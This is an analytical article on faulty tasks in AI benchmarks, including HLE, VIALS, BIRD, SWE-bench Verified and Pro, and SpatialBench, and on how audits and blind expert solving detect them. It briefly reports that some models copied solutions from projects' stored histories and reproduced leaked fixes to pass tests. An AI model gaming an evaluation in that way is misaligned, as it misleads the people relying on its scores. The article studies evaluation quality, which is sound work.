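Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the revised questions and 7.8 points overall. If the whole gain came from the revised questions, they make up 7.8 / 29.9, or 26%, of the set. The scores of the other three models in the table give the same share. So roughly a quarter of HLE's text questions had a fault in the wording or answer that the auditors thought worth correcting. Some were only formatting errors, but a plainly incorrect answer was the most common answer fault in every subject where the auditors made repairs.

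Zhai and colleagues found wrong answers in 38% of the biology and medicine questions that they did not verify in their original form. If they verified the same share of questions in biology and medicine as in the exam overall, about 28% of all biology and medicine answers were wrong, which is also close to FutureHouse's result.

After correction, the revised questions were easier than the rest for all four models. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them, compared with an estimated 24% of the others. Selecting questions that models failed would produce this pattern, because some easier questions would have got into the exam only because their reference answers were wrong. But wrong answers may also still be lowering scores on the remaining questions, which include the uncertain group. The auditors also used models' answers as evidence when they checked and repaired questions, which may have moved some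 reference answers towards what models tend to say. Human experts made the final decisions, however, and Qwen's own model gained no more than its competitors, so there is no sign that the audit favoured it.

One of the published repairs shows how difficult such decisions can be. The question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small, fast "draft" model proposes text and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects it. The acceptance probability for a proposed piece of text, *t*, is

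min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used in both roles. The contributor's answer was "less than 1", because graphics processors can carry out the two models' calculations slightly differently and produce slightly different probabilities. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the formula. An engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware might still prefer the original answer. Zhai and colleagues classify the fault as an incorrect answer, but the question could equally be underspecified, since it doesn't make clear whether it is about the algorithm or the hardware. In that case, changing the answer doesn't remove the ambiguity.

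### Blind solving in VIALS

*VIALS*, published in August 2026, cites FutureHouse's estimate and contrasts HLE with its own use of independent solving. It is a much smaller benchmark, with 161 tasks on reading laboratory images such as gels, cell-sorting plots and DNA maps. Handshake AI, the company behind it, drew the 31 contributors, 87% of whom had doctoral-level training, from its own network of experts.

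Each blind attempt by a second or third expert took 16 minutes on average, including a written justification, even though the builders describe the tasks as straightforward for a specialist. That is more than three times as long as an HLE reviewer had to spend checking a solution.

When the answers did not match, the builders could still keep a task if the experts later reached a consensus. This rule keeps sound tasks on which someone miscounted cells or misread a label. It can also let in tasks on which the experts disagreed because the question was ambiguous. One expert may persuade the others, or they may all settle on a convention that a new solver could not know. The builders do not describe giving the task to a new expert after such a discussion, so a task can stay in the benchmark even if no two people ever reached the same answer independently.

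One published task shows where this could happen. It asks solvers to rank eight samples by the amount of a protein called Nrf2, using an equals sign for ties. A darker band in the image means more protein. The reference answer puts sample 3 above sample 1 because densitometry, a software measurement of darkness, puts its band 5% higher. Four of the ten models called the two samples equal. The published part of the question doesn't specify how close two bands must be to count as tied, and a scientist judging by eye could easily call them equal too. If an expert had done so at first, the densitometry reading would probably have settled the discussion, and the task would have passed.

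The builders also accepted a range of values for some tasks. This makes sense when people differ slightly in reading a number off a plot. It is riskier when they differ because they used different methods, since a range wide enough to cover both results hides the disagreement.

The builders report neither how often the experts' first answers matched nor how many tasks were dropped, so it is unclear how much filtering and discussion shaped the set of 161 tasks.

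### What the 26.5% means

The best models on VIALS, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 26.5% when answering from the image in a single step, without tools. Blind solving makes faulty tasks a less likely explanation for much of this low score than they would be on a benchmark with weak checks. The builders also describe no rule that models had to fail a task, so there is less reason to expect the concentration of errors that affects HLE. Strict grading is also an unlikely explanation, because the automatic grader matched human graders on 99.9% of 4,685 answers.

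The strongest evidence that most of the tasks are sound is that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4% to 65.8% when it could write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images. Most answers are numbers, names or lists that a model is unlikely to guess by chance, so a solver must be able to reach about two-thirds of the reference answers from the materials, apart from any shared errors. Most of the models' failures without tools are therefore due to weakness in reading images.

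Agreement between experts matters most for the remaining third. Those tasks may be very hard, or their reference answers may depend on choices that the questions leave open. If the experts' first answers had matched on nearly all of these tasks, the low scores would suggest limits in the models' abilities. If the experts had needed discussion to agree on many of them, some of the failures would reflect problems with the tasks more than the models' limits.

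The builders argue that specialists can interpret these images quickly and without software, but they don't report how often the blind solvers reached the reference answer. That figure would also have provided a human baseline. Without it, the 26.5% shows that models do badly by the benchmark's own standard, but not how far they are behind a scientist who sees the task for the first time.

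## BIRD: two annotators writing the same database query

BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, used independent solving on a far larger scale than VIALS. Two people separately wrote a query for every question, and several teams have since audited the results.

Each task consists of a database and a question in plain English. The model has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. For the question "How many gas stations in CZE has Premium gas?", the reference query is:

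```
SELECT COUNT(GasStationID) FROM gasstations
WHERE Country = 'CZE' AND Segment = 'Premium'
```

The grader runs the model's query and the reference query, and the model passes if the results are identical. Two queries can therefore look quite different and both be right.

Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, collected 12,751 of these questions about 95 databases. Many tasks come with a short note explaining a term or formula. The public development set, which researchers use to compare systems, has 1,534 tasks, and a hidden test set has another 1,789.

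### The double-blind protocol

Eleven native English speakers wrote the questions. A separate team of database engineers and students wrote the queries for $1 each. They had to answer at least nine of ten trial questions correctly to join the team.

Two members of this team independently wrote a query for each question, and the builders ran both queries. The task went forward if the results were identical; otherwise, experts examined the queries until there was a consensus. The experts then chose a reference query, taking the one that fitted the question better and ran faster. They also checked every finished task, corrected faulty notes, and changed the conditions in a question if its query returned nothing.

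A mismatch in BIRD therefore led to adjudication, and the task usually stayed in.

Li and colleagues expected this procedure to reduce errors dramatically because they saw only a "small probability for two skillful annotators to generate the same incorrect results" on a large database. That is reasonable for unrelated mistakes, since BIRD's databases have about 549,000 rows on average and two different mistakes will rarely produce the same count. But the size of the database doesn't help when both annotators make the same mistake.

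Most of the mismatches came from questions whose intent was unclear. The worst problem was DISTINCT, an SQL keyword that removes duplicates. Some annotators used it whenever they listed things like names or cities, and others used it only when the question asked for "different" values. Li and colleagues responded by comparing results as sets, which ignores repeated rows. This works for lists but not for counts, because including duplicates changes the number returned.

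### The audit of Mini-Dev

In June 2024 BIRD's builders released Mini-Dev, 500 tasks selected from the development set. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited 498 of these tasks, excluding two duplicates.

They worked in three stages. First, SAR-Agent, an AI agent they had built on OpenAI's o3 model, investigated each task by running its own queries on the database, and flagged 274. Two of the four auditors then independently checked every flagged task, and all four discussed any disagreements. They confirmed 228. Finally, the auditors looked for the same mistakes in other tasks on the same databases and added the faults from an earlier audit by SQL experts at Arcwise. This raised the number of faulty tasks from the earlier audit's 161 (32.3%) to 263 (52.8%).

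One of the agent's reports describes a query that runs without errors but gives a badly wrong answer. The question, about a database of playing cards, is "What percentage of cards without power are in French?" Of the 31,053 cards without power, 14,892 have a French translation, or 48%. The reference query first combines the card table with a table of translations, so it counts each card once for every language it appears in and returns 13%.

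The 52.8% could be too low, because the auditors checked the unflagged tasks only for mistakes they already knew about. It could also be too high, because the auditors could see the agent's explanation when they judged each flagged task, and a plausible explanation can make a defensible query look wrong. They didn't have new experts write queries from scratch.

### A wrong note and a misleading label

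One task is to find which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The background note equates these grades with "K-12", and the reference query ranks schools by a column called "Enrollment (K-12)". But the K stands for kindergarten, so the column also counts kindergarteners.

Suppose one school has 300 pupils, 60 of them in kindergarten, and another has 280 pupils, 10 of them in kindergarten. The reference query picks the first school, but the second has more pupils in the grades the question asks about, 270 against 240. Two annotators who follow the note will both pick the first school. More care won't help, because the mistake is in the materials. A model that interprets K-12 correctly and tries to leave out kindergarten may then fail the task.

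The two annotators may not both have had this note when they wrote their queries. Li and colleagues describe notes as recorded for each query, so one of the annotators may have written it. The column name could still have led both to the same query, especially if the table had no column for grades 1 through 12 alone. In that case no query could answer the question, and the builders would have had to reword or drop it. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a corrected version of BIRD's data that leaves out such questions. One of the dropped questions asks how many products were discontinued, although the database doesn't record whether products are still on sale.

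The "rtype" column in the same schools database is a clearer example of how shared materials can cause a shared error. It distinguishes rows about schools from rows about school districts, so a query about schools needs it. But the description file given to every query annotator labels the column "unuseful", and Jin and colleagues list five tasks in which the reference query leaves it out. Two annotators who trusted the file would both have made this mistake.

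The notes strongly influence people's answers. Li and colleagues report that, on the hidden test set, human annotators matched the reference results 72% of the time without the notes and 93% with them. A wrong note can produce as much agreement as a correct one that clears up a real uncertainty.

### What a second annotator could have caught

Jin and colleagues sort the faults into four types. Some tasks have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 263.

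| Type of fault | Faulty tasks | Example | Could double-blind annotation catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The query does not follow the question | 77 | It includes boundary values that the question excludes | Often, if only one annotator slips |
| The query misreads the database | 152 | It confuses the owner of a post with its editors | Only if the annotators read the database differently |
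| The query or note relies on wrong domain knowledge | 28 | It treats K-12 as grades 1 through 12 | Rarely, unless one annotator knows the subject |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | It leaves open which of two diagnosis columns to use | Often, but adjudication can leave the ambiguity in place |

A second annotator is most useful for catching logic errors. For example, SQL's BETWEEN keyword includes both ends of a range, and some reference queries use it where the question calls for values strictly inside the range. A second annotator who wrote the condition correctly would expose the mistake only if the database contained a row exactly on the boundary, because otherwise both queries would return the same rows.

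Misreadings of the database are the largest group, and some are easier to catch than others. In a database of forum posts, one table records who owns each post and another records who edited it. Two people could easily choose different tables for a question about "his post", and their differing results would reveal the problem. With the playing cards, both could make the same mistake by combining the tables in the obvious way and forgetting that this repeats cards.

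Sometimes such a mistake doesn't change the result on the available data. One question asks for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and sorting them as text ranks an 11-minute lap as faster than a 2-minute one. No lap in the original data exposed this error, so a correct query and a faulty one gave the same result. Jin and colleagues added an invented 11-minute lap to make the faulty query fail. An agreement filter that compares results on a single database would have missed the error, even if one annotator had written the correct query.

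A second database engineer does little to catch mistakes about the subject of the data. In Formula 1 results, "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished a lap behind the winner, but some reference queries exclude these drivers as if they had not finished, an error a racing fan would have noticed. In a medical database, the supplied formula calculates a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. The result is one year too high until the patient's birthday, so annotators who applied the formula correctly would all get the same wrong ages.

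One of the ambiguous questions asks for the "Doctor's diagnosis", and two tables have a diagnosis column. If the two annotators chose different tables, their results would probably differ. But BIRD's experts could then settle on one query without changing the question, and a model would have to guess which table they had chosen. Dropping the task after the mismatch would have avoided this.

### Effects on the rankings

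To measure how much these faults matter, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from the full development set and corrected the 48 they considered faulty. They then ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. These are five of the largest changes in rank.

| System | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
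| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 71% | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 69% | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 66% | 68% | 4 | 13 |
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 (tied) | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% | 75% | 14 | 5 |

Some of CHESS's correct queries had been marked wrong. CHESS went from failing to passing on 12 tasks where the auditors corrected only the reference query, and on 11 of these its original query already matched the new reference. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost two passes that it had received because it left out DISTINCT in the same places as the human annotators.

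The rank correlation between the uncorrected sample and the full development set was 0.85, where 1 means identical order, which suggests that the 100 tasks were reasonably representative. The correlation between the uncorrected and corrected versions of the sample was only 0.32.

The exact rankings are less reliable than these figures make them look. Before the corrections, only four tasks separated seventh place from fourteenth, so a small change in score could move a system several places. With 16 systems, a correlation of 0.32 is also compatible with a true correlation from about −0.2 to 0.7. CHESS's 19-point gain is harder to dismiss, and CHESS came first or joint first in all four corrected versions the auditors tried.

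The corrections may also have favoured some systems. The auditors revised each task up to three times to reach a consensus with SAR-Agent, so the new reference queries may lean towards the kind of query a language model tends to write. When people corrected only the queries, and not the questions or notes, CHESS still led, but the correlation with the fully corrected ranking was only 0.59, so the ranking depends partly on how an auditor repairs a task.

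### SALUS and the faults that remained

In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked the full development set with an automated system. Four language models write a query for each task, and 44 rules flag signs of a fault, such as a "how many" question whose reference query does not count anything. The system combines these signals, giving each model more weight on the kinds of query it tends to handle well.

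The researchers also reviewed 200 random tasks by hand and judged 68 of them, or 34%, to be faulty. They used such samples to correct the system's own count. In the version of the development set released in November 2025, it flagged 37.2% of tasks. On the sample, it caught 86% of the faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones, so the estimated share of faulty tasks is

(0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09) ≈ 37%

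with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 43%. The estimate for an earlier version was 39%.

The November release was meant to fix these problems. The BIRD team (2025) said that five doctoral researchers reviewed every task, with support from experienced engineers. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the benchmark's website, reports an earlier check of the whole set in September 2023. Even so, 47 of the 68 faults Zhou and colleagues found by hand remained after the 2025 review. The BIRD team regards some ambiguity as inherent in language and plans to add a version in which models can ask for clarification.

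Judging whether a reference query is wrong is itself difficult. Two doctoral students reviewed 298 tasks for SALUS, including the random 200, and agreed on 86% of them, with a kappa of about 0.73. Two professors settled the rest. Teams differ even more in their estimates of how many tasks are faulty. Zhou and colleagues cite audits of the development set that found faults in 7% to 50% of tasks, and *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a manual review that corrected 412 tasks, or 27%.

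Part of the variation comes from what each team counts as a fault. Jin and colleagues include ambiguous questions. Without their 78 ambiguous tasks, the total would still be at least 185 (37% of Mini-Dev), down from 263, and it would probably be higher because some of the 78 probably had other faults too. But ambiguous questions should count when judging an agreement filter, because they have no stable solution procedure.

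SALUS also shows that language models can share errors, as annotators do. It caught 127 of 134 plainly incorrect queries and all 14 ambiguous questions, but only four of seven faults caused by inconsistent data. All four models had worked from the same flawed database, so they were unlikely to disagree. SALUS also caught all three wrong background notes, but one of them named the wrong racing driver, which is much easier to notice than a mistake about K-12.

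Zhou and colleagues calculate that with 37% of tasks faulty, a gap of less than about 5 percentage points between two systems is too small to show which is better. By that standard, the top system on the development set is indistinguishable from the next 20. They consider this margin conservative, but it assumes that corrections would, on average, change both systems' scores equally. In Jin and colleagues' sample, CHESS gained 19 points while SFT CodeS-15B lost 4. A larger benchmark would not average out such a systematic difference.

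### Shared errors or faulty adjudication

None of these audits separates the tasks on which BIRD's two annotators first agreed from those that experts had to settle. Some tasks are faulty because both annotators made the same mistake. In others, the experts may have chosen the wrong query after a mismatch, or introduced a fault when they edited a question or note. The 52.8% is therefore not the failure rate of double-blind annotation. Without a comparable set written by single annotators, it is also unclear how many errors the second annotator prevented.

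BIRD's human score gives a rough idea of how common shared errors might be. Before settling the reference queries for the hidden test set, Li and colleagues had the annotators answer its questions as an exam. With the notes, their first queries matched the eventual reference results 92.96% of the time. If this was the average for the two annotators on each question, each missed about 7%, so both matched the reference, and therefore each other, on at least 86% of the questions.

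If 37% of the test tasks are faulty, as in the development set, at most 14 percentage points could come from tasks on which at least one annotator had differed from the reference. On the remaining faulty tasks, which make up at least 23 points, or more than 60% of the faulty tasks, both annotators would have given the faulty reference result at the first attempt. Shared errors would then be the main reason faulty tasks got through.

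This calculation depends on the quality of a test set that outsiders cannot inspect and whose databases the builders created separately. Zhou and colleagues found that systems rank more similarly on the two sets than their model of the errors predicts. Similar faults in both sets could explain this, but they acknowledge that their model may instead overestimate the noise. If BIRD's builders published both annotators' original queries, outsiders could count how many of the known faults passed because the two results matched.

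## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: engineers rating whether tasks are fair

BIRD's annotators did the tasks they were checking. Fixing a software project can take hours, so builders of coding benchmarks have mostly paid engineers to read and rate each task instead. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 with the team behind the original SWE-bench benchmark.

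### From an old code change to a task

SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. A user reports a problem in an issue. A developer then submits a change that fixes it, along with new tests, and the maintainers add the change to the project. To turn this into a task, the benchmark's makers restore the code as it was before the change and give it to the model with the text of the issue.

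The model edits the code, and the grader runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the problem is gone. The second set passed before and after the fix, so it checks whether the model broke anything else. The developer's fix is the reference answer, but any edit that passes both sets counts as correct, even if it differs from that fix.

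In principle, grading with tests gives credit to every valid fix. But developers write such tests to confirm their own fix, often after a discussion that settled details missing from the issue.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The developers decided to phase the setting out, and the hidden test requires a warning in their exact words, including the version number planned for its removal. An engineer who instead makes the setting work fails the test, even though this solves the user's problem.

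### Three ratings per task

OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. To qualify, they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. They didn't need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study them.

Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague to be fair and whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions. Ratings of 2 and 3 counted as severe. OpenAI took the highest of the three ratings on each question and dropped the task if either was severe. It also dropped tasks for which a developer reported another major problem.

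At least one developer gave a severe rating to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. In all, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 539. It then cut these to 500 by keeping as many as possible of the tasks that developers expected to take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

GPT-4o's best score was 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. This suggests that the screening removed many tasks that models had little chance of passing.

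### One severe rating or three

OpenAI keeps a task only if all three developers consider its faults minor or absent. The rule doesn't require them to agree on a solution, so three developers can all call a task fair and then write fixes that behave differently, one of which fails the hidden tests.

The rule also differs from one that drops a task only when the developers agree. Suppose each developer wrongly gives a severe rating to 10% of sound tasks and misses 40% of faulty ones, and their errors are independent.

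| Severe ratings needed to drop a task | Sound tasks dropped | Faulty tasks kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of three | 27% | 6% |
| Two of three | 3% | 35% |
| All three | 0.1% | 78% |

OpenAI chose the first rule because faults are easy to miss, and accepted that it would lose some sound tasks.

The announcement has no agreement statistic, but OpenAI released the individual ratings. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University picked out the tasks on which all three developers agreed about whether there was a severe problem. The split below follows from their counts if the developers had approved all the tasks the researchers later removed from their own dataset, an assumption that fits OpenAI's percentages.

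| Ratings | Description | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None severe | 1,049 | 660 |
| Split | 589 | 718 |
| All three severe | 61 | 321 |

Of the 650 tasks whose descriptions received at least one severe rating, only 61 received three. Of the 1,039 tasks whose tests received at least one, 321 received three. If OpenAI had required three severe ratings on the same question to drop a task, it would have dropped at most 382 tasks (22%) because of their descriptions or tests.

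Chance-corrected agreement was modest too. These counts imply a Fleiss' kappa between 0.10 and 0.41 for the descriptions and between 0.36 and 0.43 for the tests, depending on how many of the split tasks had two severe ratings. OpenAI therefore dropped many tasks because of disputed ratings, and false rejections were probably common. But a lone dissenter isn't necessarily wrong and may have thought of a valid fix that the others missed.

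*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) describes a less strict rule for tasks in seven other programming languages. Two annotators rated each task separately, then reviewed each other's work and agreed on one label. The benchmark kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, or 66%, about twice OpenAI's share. Its tasks came from different projects than OpenAI's, so the rule may explain only part of the difference.

### Rating a task after seeing the fix

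As the Zhejiang researchers describe rating criteria like OpenAI's, a reviewer judges the task description with the accepted fix and the tests at hand, but a task still counts as underspecified if a necessary detail appears only in the fix or the tests. This rule is sensible but hard to follow, because someone who has just read a working answer tends to find it natural and must make an effort to imagine another.

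In one Verified task, a date form in Django, a framework for building websites, crashes when someone enters a huge year. The hidden test requires the repaired form to return exactly "0-0-0". *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that the form already returns other invalid dates as the user entered them. An engineer who follows that pattern stops the crash but fails the test. The test still looks like an ordinary check to a reviewer who has just read a fix that returns "0-0-0".

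The 2024 ratings contain signs of such shared errors. Of the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three developers had approved, the Zhejiang researchers removed 148 (22%), mostly because the test expected an exact error message that the description didn't give. The developers may have missed this because of hindsight, or they may have noticed the omission and considered it a minor fault.

Aggarwal and Hu directly tested whether seeing the fix changes reviewers' judgments, using language models in place of engineers. Two models judged 138 tasks that earlier evidence had marked as fair or unfair, once without the fix and once with it. Seeing the fix raised the kappa between them from 0.78 to 0.87 but made no measurable difference to accuracy. Together, the models caught 87% of the unfair tasks with the fix and 81% without it, and wrongly flagged 5% of the fair tasks with it and 3% without it.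 Hindsight didn't make these models more lenient, though it might still affect people. The experiment suggests that reviewers who have read the same answer can agree more without judging any better.

### The 138 problems that o3 often failed

By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, only 6 points higher than six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault the engineers reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

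Of these 82 problems, 49 had tests that required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type hints when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks comes from a change that fixed three separate issues in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

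The 82 problems make up 16.4% of Verified's 500. The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model struggled with, and faults concentrate there for the same reason as in Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, so 16.4% is a minimum. Since o3 could solve the unaudited problems consistently, their tests must accept some solutions, but they may reject other valid ones or accept wrong ones.

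Aggarwal and Hu's two models checked the whole benchmark and flagged the tests in 117 tasks (23%) as too strict. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved 31% of these tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the disputed requirements and reran 2,186 failed solutions, and 61% passed. For comparison, they made the model loosen tests that neither of the first two models had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed. The difference supports the flags, but some of the 61% may be wrong solutions that passed only because the tests were looser.

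Epoch AI was earlier confident that only 5% to 10% of Verified was faulty, largely because three people had independently screened every task. But all 82 of the faulty problems had passed that screening, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". An engineer who wrote the pylint fix from the description alone and ran the hidden tests would probably have found the fault within seconds.

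### Faulty tasks and leaked solutions

OpenAI also found that the training data of models included some of Verified's problems and solutions. This is a separate defect that raises scores by helping models pass, whereas unfair tests lower scores by failing correct solutions.

To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so a separate model checked the strongest cases to see whether it had.

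A leak can also hide an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible without such knowledge, the highest score a model could earn by skill alone would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best model's score of 80.9%.

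OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks.

### One reviewer and a longer description

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro from larger code changes, with reference fixes averaging 107 lines across four files. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes handling vague issues differently, by adding the missing information. Staff rewrote each issue and listed further requirements based on the tests and the reference fix. If the tests call a new function by name, the task is supposed to give that name. Reviewers also removed tests that were too broad or unrelated to the description, and the builders ran the reference fix several times to catch tests with inconsistent results.

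A summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* for the machine-learning conference ICML adds that a professional engineer reviewed every problem and confirmed that it was solvable. Deng and colleagues don't describe engineers solving the problems independently or several engineers rating them separately.

Without the added requirements and function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, although the model also had less information about what to build. A model's score therefore depends on how completely the writer of the task description included what the tests check.

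### Agents and engineers audit the same tasks

The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of all of them, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first checked the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways.

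| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | Several runs of AI agents, then a researcher's decision | Five engineers per task |
| Main materials | The project's code, the tests and models' attempts | The description, the tests and the reference fix |
| Tasks found broken | 200 (27.4% of 731) | 249 (34.1% of 731) |
| Weak tests as the main fault | 4.1% of 731 | 9.4% of 731 |

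Both reviews covered the same 286 tasks, so at least 163 tasks appear in both counts. The overlap is probably larger, because OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task.

OpenAI also reports that in 74% of cases, the engineers' labels for the kind of fault included a category that the agents had chosen. The engineers often chose several labels for one task, which makes some overlap likely even by chance, and OpenAI gives no chance-corrected figure.

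OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative. Some of their caution may come from being able to study nearby code to see whether the project's conventions resolved an apparent ambiguity. Weak tests also seem to account for much of the gap, since the engineers named them as the main fault in about 39 more tasks than the agents did. Such tests let incomplete solutions pass, so fixing them would lower scores.

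It isn't clear which count is closer to the truth. The engineers made an initial judgement before they read the filter's analysis, but they were reviewing tasks that the filter had already flagged as suspicious. They had also seen the reference fix, which could have made strict tests look more reasonable. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

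One of the broken tasks OpenAI discusses asks for code that turns table-of-contents entries into text. The description shows one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests expect two, so a model that follows the description exactly fails. Comparing engineers' solutions with each other wouldn't reveal this fault, because competent engineers would all follow the description and use one space. The solution procedure is stable, but the tests are wrong. A benchmark builder would find the error only by running the engineers' code against the tests.

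OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### The makers' revision

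Scale AI came closest to replying in October 2026, with a revised benchmark it built with Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's estimate in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* without disputing it. They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, together about two-thirds of the set.

More than half of these 480 tasks had defects in the grading setup, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. Another 141 had tests with unstated requirements, 15 had descriptions that contradicted the tests, and 34 had inadequate tests. These three groups total 190 tasks, or 26%, which is close to the agents' count in OpenAI's audit. The comparison is approximate because Dan and colleagues count each task once, by its main repair. They also describe an earlier round in which engineers revised 387 tasks, a number that is hard to reconcile with these categories.

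Their own audits flagged 200 tasks, the same number that OpenAI's agents found broken, but the counts are separate. In one audit, an agent compared the task descriptions with the tests and reference fixes. In the other, two models attempted every task, and a third model examined their failures. The second audit found 39 tasks that the first had missed. One of these tasks is to scan the applications on a Mac. Two attempts followed the description and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample".

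Engineers then decided which flags were correct, and found no real fault in 45 of the tasks. When a description lacked something, they added it. When the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task, because loosening a test would change what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, wrote a solution from the new description. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

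Dan and colleagues looked more closely at 27 tasks with repaired descriptions. Every system in the earlier runs had failed 18 of them, and all the leading systems now solve 15. On the full revised set, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%. Models may remember some of these fixes from training, but that doesn't easily explain why they failed the same tasks before the repairs, which is more likely due to details missing from the original descriptions.

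## SpatialBench: experts redoing every analysis from scratch

When revising SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI had engineers solve repaired tasks without seeing the reference fix. Earlier in 2026, LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software and AI agents for biologists, had gone further by having experts solve every task in SpatialBench, its benchmark of data analysis in spatial biology.

Spatial biology measures which genes are active in a tissue and where. A typical dataset is a table of RNA counts, with a row for each cell or small patch of tissue and a column for each gene. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) began with 146 tasks and later grew to 159. In each task, an agent receives real data from partway through an analysis and has to carry out the next step, such as removing low-quality cells or finding the genes that mark a cell type. An automatic grader checks the answer, and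 accepts a numerical answer if it is within a set tolerance of the reference answer.

Workman and colleagues had tried to avoid underspecified tasks by refining each one with the scientists who contributed it, until the answer seemed "stable under reasonable analysis choices", and by excluding tasks that they couldn't grade robustly. But these contributors already knew which analysis the task was based on. In the talk *Verifiable Environments for AI in Biology*, LatchBio's co-founder Workman (2026) recalls that the team realised many of its assumptions were bad after reading newer models' attempts in early 2026.

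### Two rounds of attempts

LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench* describes the check that followed. Six experts divided the 159 tasks among themselves, about 26 each. For each task, they received only the prompt and the data, and returned their code and an answer in the same format agents use. The existing grader marked the answers. If a task required several values, all of them had to be right.

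The experts passed 94 tasks. LatchBio sorted the failures into poor effort, serious attempts with a mistake in the analysis, unexplained mismatches with the reference answer, and ambiguous or weak tasks. It blames the poor effort mainly on the schedule, which required five or six tasks a day for a week.

In the second round, 28 experts each had two days to solve about three tasks from scratch. The tasks were the 65 failed tasks and 10 controls, two for each measurement technology, which LatchBio had drawn at random from the tasks that passed. Every task went to a different expert than in the first round.

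| | Tasks attempted | Tasks passed | Share passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round one, all tasks | 159 | 94 | 59% |
| Round two, earlier failures | 65 | 21 | 32% |
| Round two, controls | 10 | 8 | 80% |

LatchBio kept every task that an expert had passed at least once, including the two controls that experts failed in the second round. This left 94 + 21 = 115 tasks, which it named SpatialBench Verified. LatchBio removed the 44 tasks (28% of the benchmark) that experts failed twice.

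### The microglia task

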